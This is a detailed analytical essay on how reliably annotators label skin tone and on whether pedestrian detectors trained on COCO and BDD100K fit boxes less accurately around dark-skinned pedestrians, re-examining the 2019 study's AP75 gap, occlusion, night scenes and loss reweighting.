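| Dataset | Location | Light | Dark | Unknown | Dark among labelled | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 88.6% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 12.0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | Beijing | 46.8% | 0.7% | 48.1% | 1.4% | 32.1% |
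| CityPersons | Mostly German cities | 78.3% | 3.1% | 15.5% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| EuroCity Persons | 12 European countries | 62.5% | 1.9% | 33.0% | 3.0% | 28.4% |
| BDD100K | United States | 56.9% | 11.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 26.7% |
| nuImages | Boston and Singapore | 68.7% | 18.0% | 11.5% | 20.8% | 22.6% |

Only the two datasets with American footage contain a substantial share of people labelled dark. The Beijing dataset consists mainly of cyclists. Nearly half of them are labelled "unknown", and Fernández Llorca and colleagues suspect this is because they were wrapped up against cold weather.

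For BDD100K, the 28.8% of unknowns is very close to the 29% of training pedestrians without a usable label in the 2019 study. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the 2019 figure includes split votes and boxes with no person in them. Still, both teams, using different methods, left more than a quarter of the people they tried to label without a skin tone, even after excluding those who appeared smallest in the images.

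The two studies agree less well on the share of people with dark skin. Fernández Llorca and colleagues' annotators put 17% of the labelled people in BDD100K in the dark group, against 22% in the 2019 study. The samples are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be chance. The lower cutoff might explain it, because it brought in smaller boxes. But if the two teams labelled the larger boxes alike, only about 11% of the labelled people in the smaller boxes could be in the dark group, half the share in the larger ones. That's possible if darker skin is harder to identify at a distance and more often ends up as "unknown". Including riders or matching skin to a coloured button may also have contributed. Both teams released their labels, so comparing them pedestrian by pedestrian would be a much better check than comparing totals.

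### Agreement among the five annotators

To measure agreement, Fernández Llorca and colleagues had all five annotators label the same subset of people, at least 6% of the total. Only one annotator labelled each remaining person, so most of the labels were not decided by a vote.

Two annotators chosen at random gave the same person the same skin-tone label 73.5% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the five attributes of people. All five annotators agreed on 3,075 of 5,833 people, or 53%. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe their disagreement percentages as the chance that a label was not unanimous, but these vote counts suggest that the percentages are closer to the chance that two annotators disagree.

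Some agreement happens by luck, particularly when one answer is much more common than the others. Fernández Llorca and colleagues allowed for this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. For skin tone, *P<sub>e</sub>* was 0.481, so kappa is (0.735 − 0.481) / (1 − 0.481), or 0.49. Under Fleiss's guidelines, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues call arbitrary, a kappa from 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good.

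Kappa was 0.62 for sex and 0.84 for means of transport. Only age had a lower kappa than skin tone, at 0.42, and for a different reason. Annotators agreed on age about 95% of the time, but because nearly everyone in the images is an adult, chance would have produced 91% agreement. The annotators also labelled the colour of vehicles, choosing from nine options, and their kappa of 0.64 was higher than for whether a person's skin was light or dark.

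Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that many disagreements are mild, such as one annotator choosing "unknown" where the other four chose "light". Their vote counts show that annotators disagreed about the skin tone of 2,758 people, and that at least one annotator chose "unknown" in about four-fifths of those cases.

In the remaining 555 cases, all five annotators chose either light or dark but disagreed, and 203 of these were three-to-two splits. For sex, there were only 184 such conflicts. Across the six datasets, annotators labelled about 7.5% of people as dark. At that rate, a typical annotator would have called roughly 440 of the 5,833 people dark, fewer than the 555 on whom the annotators disagreed.

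## How far people agree when they label skin tone

The Joint Research Centre's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.49 for skin tone. This could be because the street images were poor or because skin tone is hard to label in any image. In other studies, annotators labelled larger and clearer pictures, mostly portraits, and still disagreed often, usually by one step of the scale. In some cases, nearly all of them tended to err in the same direction.

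### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, but it compares exactly two annotators and works out chance from how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 crops, each call 80 people light and 20 dark, and give the same answer for 90 of them. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is

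$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.69$$

If each annotator had called 50 people light and 50 dark, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of people in the pictures as well as on the annotators.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a ten-tone scale, two annotators who choose tones 4 and 5 disagree as much as two who choose 1 and 10. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. So does Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with any number of annotators and with missing labels:

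$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave the same person, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the labels. For numbered tones, researchers often measure disagreement as the squared difference between the two numbers. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

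Several studies also report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in the labels that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than from the annotators.

### Why alpha can be high when exact agreement is low

Matias and colleagues assembled Skin Tone in the Wild, a dataset of 42,313 face images of 3,564 people, from existing collections. One annotator gave every person a Monk tone, and two more labelled a subset of 1,000 people, 100 for each tone. All three used on-screen reference photographs and a ten-page protocol with instructions not to infer anything from race or lighting. On average, two annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but they were within one tone 88% of the time, and alpha was 0.935.

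Two annotators can disagree on the exact tone of most people and still have a high Krippendorff's alpha if their labels are close. In a small example, ten people each have a different Monk tone, from 1 to 10. Annotator A labels them all correctly. Annotator B swaps tones 1 and 2, 5 and 6, and 9 and 10, but labels the other four people correctly. The annotators agree exactly on 40% of people, and their squared differences average 0.6. Two labels drawn at random from all 20 have an average squared difference of 17.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.6/17.4, or 0.97.

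The table repeats this with less varied groups of ten. The annotators again match on four people and differ by one tone on six.

| Tones in the group | Same tone | Within one tone | Expected squared difference | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person of each tone, 1–10 | 40% | 100% | 17.4 | 0.97 |
| Two each of 3 and 6, three each of 4 and 5 | 40% | 100% | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Five each of 4 and 5 | 40% | 100% | 0.5 | −0.14 |

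The annotators are equally precise in every row. Alpha falls because a one-tone disagreement is small compared with the full scale but large compared with the differences within a narrow group.

Choosing 100 people per tone therefore helped Matias and colleagues reach a high alpha. If their labels were spread evenly over the ten tones, the standard deviation would be 2.9 tones, and an alpha of 0.935 would correspond to an average squared difference of about 1.1 between two annotators' labels for the same person. In a group whose labels had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same disagreements would give an alpha of about 0.76. The high alpha is good evidence that annotators can tell very light skin from very dark skin, but little evidence that they can tell neighbouring tones apart.

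*Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower agreement among three annotators who labelled crops of the foreheads and cheeks of 90 hospital patients. Alpha was only 0.41 on both the Monk and the Fitzpatrick scale. The patients were not selected to cover the scale evenly, and their narrower range of skin tones probably explains part of the low agreement. The annotators also seem to have used the numbers differently. Kendall's W, which compares only the order in which annotators rank people, was 0.85 for the Monk scale, so they largely agreed on who was darker than whom. Each annotator was also fairly consistent when labelling the same crop again.

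This pattern would arise if one annotator tended to give everyone darker ratings than the others. In an audit that splits people into light and dark groups, that annotator and another could rank all the pedestrians in the same order and still put many of them in different groups.

### Examples, faces and the order of the scale

People disagree about skin tone even when the photographs are good. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to two sets of nearly 1,000 mugshots, all of Black men in front of a grey background. All three agreed on 36% of one set and 31% of the other. At least two agreed on over 93% of each set, so a two-of-three vote would have labelled almost every image and hidden how rarely all three agreed.

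Krishnapriya and colleagues then tried to make the ratings more consistent. Showing the raters an example face for each type did not help, and their answers still centred on different types. Using the grey background to correct the colours helped slightly. After both changes, every pair of raters was within one type of each other on at least 89% of images. The task was harder than sorting people into light and dark, because everyone pictured was a Black man.

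Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, tested how the design of the task affects the labels. They recruited 165 annotators in the United States and gave each of them six images. They varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its direction (light to dark or dark to light) and the type of image (portraits or medical photographs of skin conditions without a full face), which made eight combinations with about 20 annotators in each. Annotators marked the two ends of a range on a continuous line instead of picking one tone, so Barrett and colleagues could measure both how much annotators differed from each other and how unsure each one was.

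Only the type of image significantly affected agreement between annotators, who agreed more on portraits than on photographs of diseased skin. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a face gives annotators more information, but may also lead them to use race or ethnicity as a guide. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a face, because the two types of image also differ in other ways.

Individual annotators were generally surer, giving narrower ranges, when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they used the Fitzpatrick scale on the medical photographs. Barrett and colleagues think the unfamiliar order may have made people more careful. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.029), and narrower ranges are not necessarily more accurate.

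Annotators also marked their own skin tone on the line. Their own tone was not significantly related to the tones they gave other people or to the width of their ranges. However, 78% of the annotators were White and only about 11 people were Black, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Barrett and colleagues also reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that used skin-tone labels. Only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. The 2019 pedestrian study was one of the nine, so its labels are better documented than most.

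### Comparing annotators with the scale's creator

Annotators can agree with each other and still use a scale differently from how its creator intended. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) could check this in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* because Ellis Monk, who created the scale, was a co-author. Their Monk Skin Tone Examples dataset (MST-E) contains 1,515 photographs of 19 people who together cover all ten tones. The photographs vary in pose, expression and lighting, and some show people in face masks. Monk decided on a tone for each person and chose the photograph that showed it best, which the researchers paired with a badly lit one.

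Schumann and colleagues had five photographers in India and five in the United States label both sets of photographs, about a week apart. They chose photographers because dermatologists in a pilot study had tried to judge the colour of skin under clothing. The median answer from the photographers in India was within one tone of Monk's for 89% of images, compared with 83% for those in the United States.

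The researchers then hired trained annotators without special expertise in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Five annotators in each country labelled each image, giving 25 labels per image. Their combined median was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, and Schumann and colleagues conclude that labelling does not require experts. The average distance from Monk's tone was 0.78 in both good and poor light. This suggests that lighting made little difference, but an average so close to 1 also suggests that the median differed from Monk's exact tone for most people. Monk also judged by eye, so his labels show how he intended the scale to be used rather than what an instrument would measure.

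Annotators from different countries also labelled skin tone differently. Monk placed one person in the dataset at tone 6, while the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the American photographers mostly chose 5 to 7. Only three of 36 such comparisons were statistically significant, and about two would be by chance, so the photographers' labels alone are weak evidence. Labels from the larger group of hired annotators also differed significantly by region, both on MST-E and on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

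To decide how many annotators an image needs, Schumann and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of *k* labels from the reliability *r* of one label:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If one label has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of ten has 0.91. Schumann and colleagues suggest that five annotators, one from each of five regions, are enough for clear images. For difficult images they recommend at least ten, two from each region, instead of the usual three. The regional spread matters because ten annotators from one place may share a bias.

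### What a two-way split does to disagreement

The pedestrian studies use two groups rather than ten tones, which removes most disagreements but not those near the dividing line. To see why, suppose an annotator picks a person's true Monk tone half the time, one tone lighter a quarter of the time and one tone darker a quarter of the time. Two such annotators, working independently, would choose the same tone 37.5% of the time and be within one tone 87.5% of the time. If the people being labelled were spread evenly over the scale, the annotators' alpha would be about 0.94. All three figures are very close to those Matias and colleagues report.

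If tones 1–5 count as light and 6–10 as dark, two annotators who label a tone 2 person 1 and 3 still agree on the group. They never disagree about the group for people with tones 1–4 or 7–10. For someone with tone 5, each annotator has a 25% chance of choosing 6. They disagree about the group when exactly one of them does so, which has a probability of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The probability of disagreement is the same for tone 6.

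If people are spread evenly over the ten tones, the annotators disagree about the group for 7.5% of them and about the exact tone for 62.5%. All of the disagreement about groups concerns people with tones 5 and 6. If half the people in a sample had those tones, the annotators would disagree about the group for about 19% of the sample. Real annotators sometimes miss by more than one tone, so they would also put some people with other tones in the wrong group.

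Crowdsourced labels show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, crowd workers assigned Fitzpatrick types to magnified photographs of skin from 64 patients. Their labels matched the types dermatologists assigned in person 80% of the time for type VI and 74% for type I, but only 36% for type IV, the lightest of the types usually grouped as dark. Two things exaggerate the contrast. Types I and VI each have only one neighbouring type, so there are fewer ways to be off by one, and the dermatologists based their types on how patients said they burn and tan, not on how their skin looked.

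### Errors that annotators share

When a picture misleads all the annotators, adding more of them can make the label worse. Suppose a person with tone 5, who belongs in the light group, stands in shade that makes the same imaginary annotators as before all see them as one tone darker. The table shows how likely a majority vote is to call this person dark.

| Number of annotators | Normal light | Shade that misleads everyone by one tone |
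|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 5% | 95% |

Extra votes make the wrong label less likely in normal light but more likely in the misleading shade. Any two annotators still put the person in the same group 62.5% of the time in either light. Kappa, alpha and the Spearman–Brown formula can't be used to detect this kind of error, because they are based only on how annotators compare with each other.

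Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, directly measured an error that people share when they rate skin tone. They had colorimeter readings for four Black and four White people, photographed each person with three cameras, and had 1,523 volunteers rate one photograph of each person. Half the volunteers used the Monk scale and half used a new ten-step scale. Two of the Black people had skin about as light as two of the White people. Yet volunteers rated Black people about 2.1 Monk tones darker than White people with the same measured skin colour.

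Asian, Black, Hispanic and White volunteers all did this, so a more diverse group of annotators would not have removed the error. The lightness of the faces in the photographs did not explain it. The volunteers' own race mattered much less. White volunteers chose tones about 0.3 darker than Black volunteers did, a difference that would have been hard to detect in *Skin Deep* with so few Black annotators. The experiment's main weakness is that it used photographs of only eight people, so the 2.1 figure could be quite different for photographs of other people.

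On average, the volunteers rated every photograph of a White person below tone 5 and every photograph of a Black person above it. Splitting the scale in two at tone 5 would have sorted these eight people perfectly by race, even though some of them had equally light skin. Annotators would probably have agreed closely on such labels, and an auditor could easily have mistaken that agreement for proof that the labels measured skin tone.

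The volunteers largely corrected for the camera. One camera produced faces about 22 units of L* darker than another. If people had simply matched the colours on the screen, this would have shifted their ratings by about 2.5 Monk tones, but the actual shift was 0.3. People use more than pixel colour when they judge a portrait, which helps them avoid some lighting errors but can also lead to errors based on race.

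The way the scale or the skin is shown can also make raters choose lighter or darker tones overall. In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, 1,747 people rating their own skin chose Monk tones about 0.7 lighter when the scale appeared on a white background than on a grey one. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, raters who used photographs taken in white light chose tones 0.7 lighter, on average, than raters who saw the same skin in person. Raters who used photographs taken in cross-polarised light, which cuts glare, chose slightly darker tones than the in-person raters.

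Instruments could expose such errors, but their readings do not always match. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* reports that two commercial devices differed by an average of 36 degrees of ITA on the same foreheads. People judging by eye tended to rate skin as lighter than either device did. An auditor who found a difference between annotators' labels and an instrument's readings would still have to decide how much of it came from the instrument.

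### From portraits to street crops

Most of these annotators saw large, clear faces, but annotators of street images see much less detail. The head of a pedestrian who just meets the 10,000-pixel cutoff is about 20 pixels tall, and the person may be facing away. Krishnapriya and colleagues expected far more inconsistency on uncontrolled images than on their mugshots, and annotators in *Skin Deep* agreed less when they couldn't see a face. In the BDD100K pilot, even a single annotator gave different answers when shown the same crop again.

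Annotators probably agree no more often on street crops than on portraits, provided that they answer the same question. Agreement on a light-or-dark label could exceed the 38.8% reported for ten tones, because a two-way label is much easier to agree on. It would be fairer to compare how well the same people agree when they sort both portraits and street crops into the same two groups.

The best evidence against a large drop in agreement comes from Open Images. Schumann and colleagues found ICCs of 0.875 to 0.91 on its faces, similar to those for the MST-E portraits, although the lighting varied and the skin tones were not balanced. But every image in that sample contained a visible face, and the annotators saw the whole photograph beside the close-up, whereas the 2019 crowd workers saw only a crop of the pedestrian.

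That missing context could also change which errors annotators share. People who corrected for the camera or the light in a portrait had a clear face to work from, and often a background. When a pedestrian's face is a dark blur, an annotator may mistake shade for dark skin, guess from hair and clothing, or choose "cannot be determined". None of the portrait studies measured how often people do each of these.

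## The 2019 study: a gap in how tightly boxes fit

Wilson and colleagues scored detectors separately on 387 pedestrians labelled light-skinned and 100 labelled dark-skinned in the BDD100K validation images. The detectors did almost equally well on both groups when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count, but much worse on the dark-skinned group when it needed 0.75. They seem to have found people in both groups about equally often, but drawn less accurate boxes around those labelled dark-skinned.

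### Scores at IoU 0.5 and 0.75

Wilson and colleagues tested eight publicly available models, four versions of Faster R-CNN and four of Mask R-CNN. In Faster R-CNN, one network proposes regions that may contain an object, then a second classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN also traces the object's outline. The versions differ in their backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features from the image. All eight models were trained on everyday photographs from MS COCO, and none on BDD100K.

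These are the averages over the eight models:

| Score | Light | Dark | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP50 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 |
| AP75 | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 |
| AP (average over ten IoU thresholds) | 59.2% | 54.6% | 4.6 |

All eight models had a higher AP75 for light-skinned pedestrians, by 6.3 to 16.4 points. At AP50, two of the models did better on dark-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues write that all the models scored higher on light-skinned pedestrians, which is true of AP and AP75 but not of AP50.

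Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered average precision by 24.9 points for the light-skinned group and 35.5 points for the dark-skinned group. Nearly all of the AP75 gap therefore comes from boxes that overlap a person well enough to pass at 0.5 but not at 0.75.

The gap at 0.75 was also unusually wide. If the average difference over ten thresholds was 4.6 points, the eight thresholds other than 0.5 and 0.75 must have averaged about 4.3. Wilson and colleagues had a good reason to emphasise 0.75, because BDD100K's own detection challenge uses it, but a reader who saw only that figure would overestimate the disparity. *New study finds AV tech less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians* (McGinnis, 2020) reported that detection was five points less accurate for dark-skinned people, which matches the difference in overall AP. AP does not measure the share of people missed, which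 Wilson and colleagues do not report.

The near-equality at 0.5 may hold only for large pedestrians, who are easy to detect, because the 10,000-pixel cutoff excluded smaller ones. One of the eight models, Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer backbone, had an AP50 of over 91% for both groups but only 56.9% for all the people in the validation images. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for a gap between the groups. The models might still detect distant people with dark skin less often than distant people with light skin.

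### Whether a loose box matters for braking

A car can often brake for a person even if the box around them fits badly. How bad the fit can be depends on the direction of the error and on how the rest of the car's software uses the box.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, worked out how much a car's software would have to enlarge a predicted box to be sure of covering the whole object. If the IoU is at least α, enlarging the box around its centre by the factor

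$$k = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

is always enough. The factor is 3 for an IoU of 0.5 and 1.67 for 0.75. In the worst case, the predicted box has the right height but covers only one side of the person. If the true box is 80 pixels wide and the IoU is 0.5, the predicted box is 40 pixels wide. It has to grow to 120 pixels to reach the person's far side, because it grows equally in both directions.

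Errors are usually much smaller than this. Schuster and colleagues ran a detector on images from a driving simulator and measured how much its boxes had to be widened to cover the full width of cars. Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 had to be widened by a factor of 1.075 on average and 2.26 at most. Boxes around pedestrians can need more widening than the average for cars, and *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) includes two that had to be made 1.8 and 1.9 times as wide.

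Sideways errors of this kind are small in metres. The definition of IoU means that at most half of a person's width can lie outside the box at an IoU of 0.5, and at most a quarter at 0.75. For someone 60 centimetres wide, that is 30 or 15 centimetres. Path-planning software normally keeps a car some distance from every object. A car keeping the 50-centimetre margin that Schuster and colleagues use in an example would stay clear of the whole person in both cases.

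Errors in height could matter more, because a camera system may use the height of a box to estimate how far away the person is. An IoU of 0.75 allows a box to be a quarter too short, which would make a person 12 metres away appear to be 16 metres away. A car travelling at 40 km/h that braked just hard enough to stop in 16 metres would hit that person at 20 km/h. An IoU of 0.5 allows a box to be half the right height, which would make the same person appear to be 24 metres away. But a car updates its estimate many times a second, and it may also measure distance with radar or lidar (which uses laser light), so one bad box rarely determines whether the car hits someone.

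The people in this comparison were close enough for such errors to matter for safety. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as safety-critical if it is nearer than the distance the car needs to stay safe. The farthest adults were probably about 12 metres away, and a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay.

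IoU measures the size of an error but not its kind. A box that encloses a person completely but has twice the area of the true box has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box that covers only the person's upper half. The first box is much safer, because it would only make the car keep too far away. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) therefore matches boxes by the share of the true box they cover, which is 100% for the first and 50% for the second. *EC-IoU* (2024) adjusts IoU for where the error lies relative to the car.

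Wilson and colleagues do not report whether the loose boxes around dark-skinned pedestrians were too small, too large or off to one side, so the AP75 gap could reflect a real difference in risk or a harmless difference in how the models outline people. They released their annotations, the model weights and a script that reproduces their tables, which others could use to check how the boxes were wrong.

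### Bags, umbrellas and hidden legs

A predicted box can also fail at 0.75 because the detector and the annotators include different things in a person's box. Wilson and colleagues note that MS COCO has separate categories for objects such as umbrellas and suitcases, and that its person boxes generally exclude them. BDD100K's annotators often included them.

A prediction can fail at an IoU threshold of 0.75 even when the model has made no error that matters to the pedestrian. Suppose a model draws an accurate box of 80 × 200 pixels around someone's body, but the annotator's box also includes a suitcase and measures 110 × 200 pixels. The IoU is 80/110, or 0.73, so the prediction passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75. If the annotator's box included an open umbrella instead, it might measure 120 × 230 pixels, and the IoU would be 0.58.

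Such rules vary between datasets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) gives annotators precise definitions, under which a backpack is part of the person wearing it but a trolley that touches the ground is not. According to *CrowdHuman* (2018), person boxes in COCO cover only the visible parts of the body, while those in KITTI also cover parts hidden behind a car or another person.

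These differences lower AP75 for everyone. They would produce a gap between the groups only if the dark-skinned people in this sample carried bulky things more often or were more often partly hidden. A small number of such people would be enough, because if AP75 is roughly the share of people with a well-fitting box, 11 more well-fitting boxes among the 100 dark-skinned pedestrians would have closed the gap.

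Wilson and colleagues did not count bags, but another of their experiments gives some evidence on whether belongings were part of the problem. They trained Faster R-CNN with the 50-layer backbone on BDD100K itself, so that it could learn how boxes are drawn in that dataset. The AP75 gap was 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the same design trained on COCO. The gap narrowed because the score for light-skinned pedestrians fell, while the score for dark-skinned pedestrians hardly changed (53.5% with BDD100K training and 53.6% with COCO). If bags and umbrellas had been the main problem, training on BDD100K should have raised the score for dark-skinned pedestrians.

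### Occluded people and the training images

Wilson and colleagues then looked for differences between the groups that might explain the gap, starting with occlusion. Detectors do worse on people who are partly hidden, and one group might appear in crowds more often. When they left out everyone marked as occluded, AP75 rose for both groups, but the gap widened slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. They concluded that occlusion was not the cause.

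The idea for this test came from a surprising result that they report in an appendix. Because the eight COCO models had never trained on BDD100K, its training images could serve as a second test set, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. In these images the AP75 gap was gone:

| Images | People included | Light AP50 | Dark AP50 | Light AP75 | Dark AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | All labelled | 92.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
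| Validation | Not occluded | 94.9% | 94.8% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Training | All labelled | 90.7% | 93.2% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Training | Not occluded | 94.6% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 65.1% |

At AP50, all eight models did better on the dark-skinned people in the training images, but the main text cites those images as support, stating that the gap persists there. The appendix, however, says that the gap "did not seem to persist", and suggests that either chance produced the validation result or the training and validation images differed in some important way.

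Wilson and colleagues favour the second explanation, because removing occluded people brought back an AP75 gap of 3.5 points in the training images. But that gap is less than a third of the one in the validation images, and the same comparison shows a slight advantage for dark-skinned people at AP50.

The same figures allow a rough estimate for the occluded people the researchers removed. In the training images, annotators had marked 32% of the light-skinned people and 28% of the dark-skinned people as occluded. If AP75 for a whole group is roughly the weighted average of its parts, it was about 48% for occluded light-skinned people and 55% for occluded dark-skinned people. By this estimate, the models fitted boxes better to light-skinned people when people were in plain view, and better to dark-skinned people when they were partly hidden. It is reasonable to compare only people in plain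 view, because they are more alike in difficulty. But a car also has to avoid people who are partly hidden, and the researchers chose this comparison after the first one had shown no gap.

Different labelling habits may also have contributed, since crowd workers labelled the training images and the researchers the validation images.

### Night, neighbourhood and group size

Wilson and colleagues next tested whether darkness could explain the gap, because it lowers the contrast between a person and the background. They used the model trained on BDD100K. By day, its AP75 was 63.9% for light-skinned pedestrians and 58.4% for dark-skinned pedestrians. At night the order reversed, with 41.7% for light-skinned pedestrians and 53.2% for dark-skinned pedestrians.

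The night result is based on 69 light-skinned and only 15 dark-skinned people, so a single dark-skinned pedestrian changes that group's share with a good box by nearly 7 percentage points. Wilson and colleagues caution that the reversal may be due to the small sample. They conclude only that there is no evidence that time of day causes the overall gap. About 19% of the light-skinned and 17% of the dark-skinned pedestrians with a known time appear at night, which supports this conclusion because neither group was much more likely to appear in difficult scenes.

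The time-of-day figures also suggest how much a few people can affect the result. Averaging the day and night figures, weighted by the number of people, gives an AP75 of about 59.7% for the light-skinned group, almost the same as its overall 59.8%, and 57.5% for the dark-skinned group, well above its overall 53.5%. The day and night groups leave out ten dark-skinned pedestrians, who seem to account for more than half of this model's 6.3-point gap. This is only a rough estimate, because AP does not average exactly like this.

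The groups' surroundings could also differ in ways other than occlusion and darkness. In *ICON²*, Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) criticise comparing groups directly without allowing for such differences. (Judy Hoffman co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 study.) They compared New York neighbourhoods in BDD100K by income and found that pedestrians in low-income areas had an AP of 38.6%, against 29.7% in high-income areas. This gap is wider than the one in overall AP between the skin-tone groups. Of the five explanations they examined, occlusion looked the most likely, but comparing only people with the same occlusion status reduced the variation between areas by less than a tenth. The camera's location can evidently affect pedestrian scores a good deal, for reasons that are hard to identify.

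Sudhakar and colleagues also point out that AP depends on how many people are in a group. If a detector finds a share *R* of the *N* people in a group and returns *F* false boxes, its precision is

$$P = \frac{R \times N}{R \times N + F}$$

Suppose a detector finds 90% of each group and 20 false boxes count against each. Precision is then 95% for the 387 light-skinned people and 82% for the 100 dark-skinned people, although the detector found the same share of each group. Sudhakar and colleagues correct for this by using the average group size for *N* in both calculations. Wilson and colleagues describe no such correction, but they did ignore people too small to label, so boxes around those people did not count as false.

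Group size probably does not explain most of the AP75 gap. The validation images had 3.9 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned people, and the training images had 3.5 times as many. An effect of group size should have appeared in both sets, but the training images had no gap.

### Scarce data and low weight in training

The imbalance in the training images could also affect what a model learns in two ways, both often called "biased data". First, fewer examples of dark-skinned people give a model less information about how they look. Second, training normally minimises the sum of the errors on all examples, so a group with 3.5 times as many people has up to 3.5 times as much influence on the result. More images of dark-skinned people would help with both problems. Giving the existing examples of them more weight in training can help only with the second, but it requires no new images.

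Wilson and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving errors on dark-skinned people more weight. They write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\text{Total loss} = \frac{\alpha_L}{N_L}\sum_{\text{light}} \ell + \frac{\alpha_D}{N_D}\sum_{\text{dark}} \ell + \frac{\alpha_O}{N_O}\sum_{\text{other}} \ell$$

Here ℓ is the error on one example, each *N* is the number of examples in a group, and each α is that group's weight. "Other" covers everything else, including background. The weight applies to both parts of the error, one for recognising a person and one for placing the box. Wilson and colleagues kept α<sub>L</sub> and α<sub>O</sub> at 1 and varied α<sub>D</sub>.

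The printed formula is slightly misleading. It divides each sum by the size of its group, which would already give both groups equal influence when all the weights are 1. Wilson and colleagues' appendix and released code instead multiply the error on each person by the weight, without dividing by group size. A weight of 1 then amounts to ordinary training, and a weight of about 3.5 gives the two groups equal influence.

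They trained Faster R-CNN ten times at each weight. The last column gives the dark-skinned group's share of the total weight on people with a skin-tone label, based on the version in the code.

| Weight on dark | Light AP75 | Dark AP75 | Gap | Dark share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% ± 1.0 | 53.5% ± 1.7 | 6.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 60.8% ± 1.7 | 55.7% ± 3.3 | 5.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 63.4% ± 1.8 | 58.3% ± 2.9 | 5.1 | 46% |
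| 5 | 63.0% ± 1.9 | 57.3% ± 2.3 | 5.7 | 59% |
| 10 | 62.1% ± 1.5 | 56.3% ± 2.0 | 5.8 | 74% |

At a weight of 3, AP75 for dark-skinned pedestrians rose by 4.8 points, almost reaching the level for light-skinned pedestrians in ordinary training. It also rose by 3.6 points for light-skinned pedestrians, so the gap narrowed by only 1.2 points. A change that small could easily come from random variation between training runs.

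Wilson and colleagues reasonably take the results as a sign that reweighting can help dark-skinned pedestrians without harming others, but the results are poor evidence that low weight caused the gap. If low weight were the cause, the gap should have kept shrinking, and perhaps reversed, as the weight on dark-skinned pedestrians increased. It was still 5.8 points when they had three-quarters of the weight.

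The improvement for both groups may have little to do with skin tone. Everyone labelled "dark" had a large box, so giving them more weight in training also increased the penalty for inaccurate boxes around large, nearby people. Giving the same extra weight to 789 randomly chosen pedestrians with large boxes would have tested this.

One could test whether scarce data caused the gap by removing light-skinned people from the training images until the groups were equal in size, then checking whether the gap closed. Neither explanation based on BDD100K's imbalance can account for the larger gap in the eight COCO models, which never trained on BDD100K, though COCO may have its own imbalance.

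### Sampling error with 100 people

Wilson and colleagues are candid about how few people their comparison includes. They estimate how far a score on *n* people could be from the score on an unlimited number of similar people with the formula

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *k* is the number of models and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. For one model, a 5% risk and 100 dark-skinned people, this is √(ln 20 / 100) = √(3.00 / 100), or 0.17. The true AP could therefore be 17 points higher or lower. For the 387 light-skinned people the margin is nearly 9 points. If the margins have to hold for all eight models at once, the one for dark-skinned people grows to 23 points.

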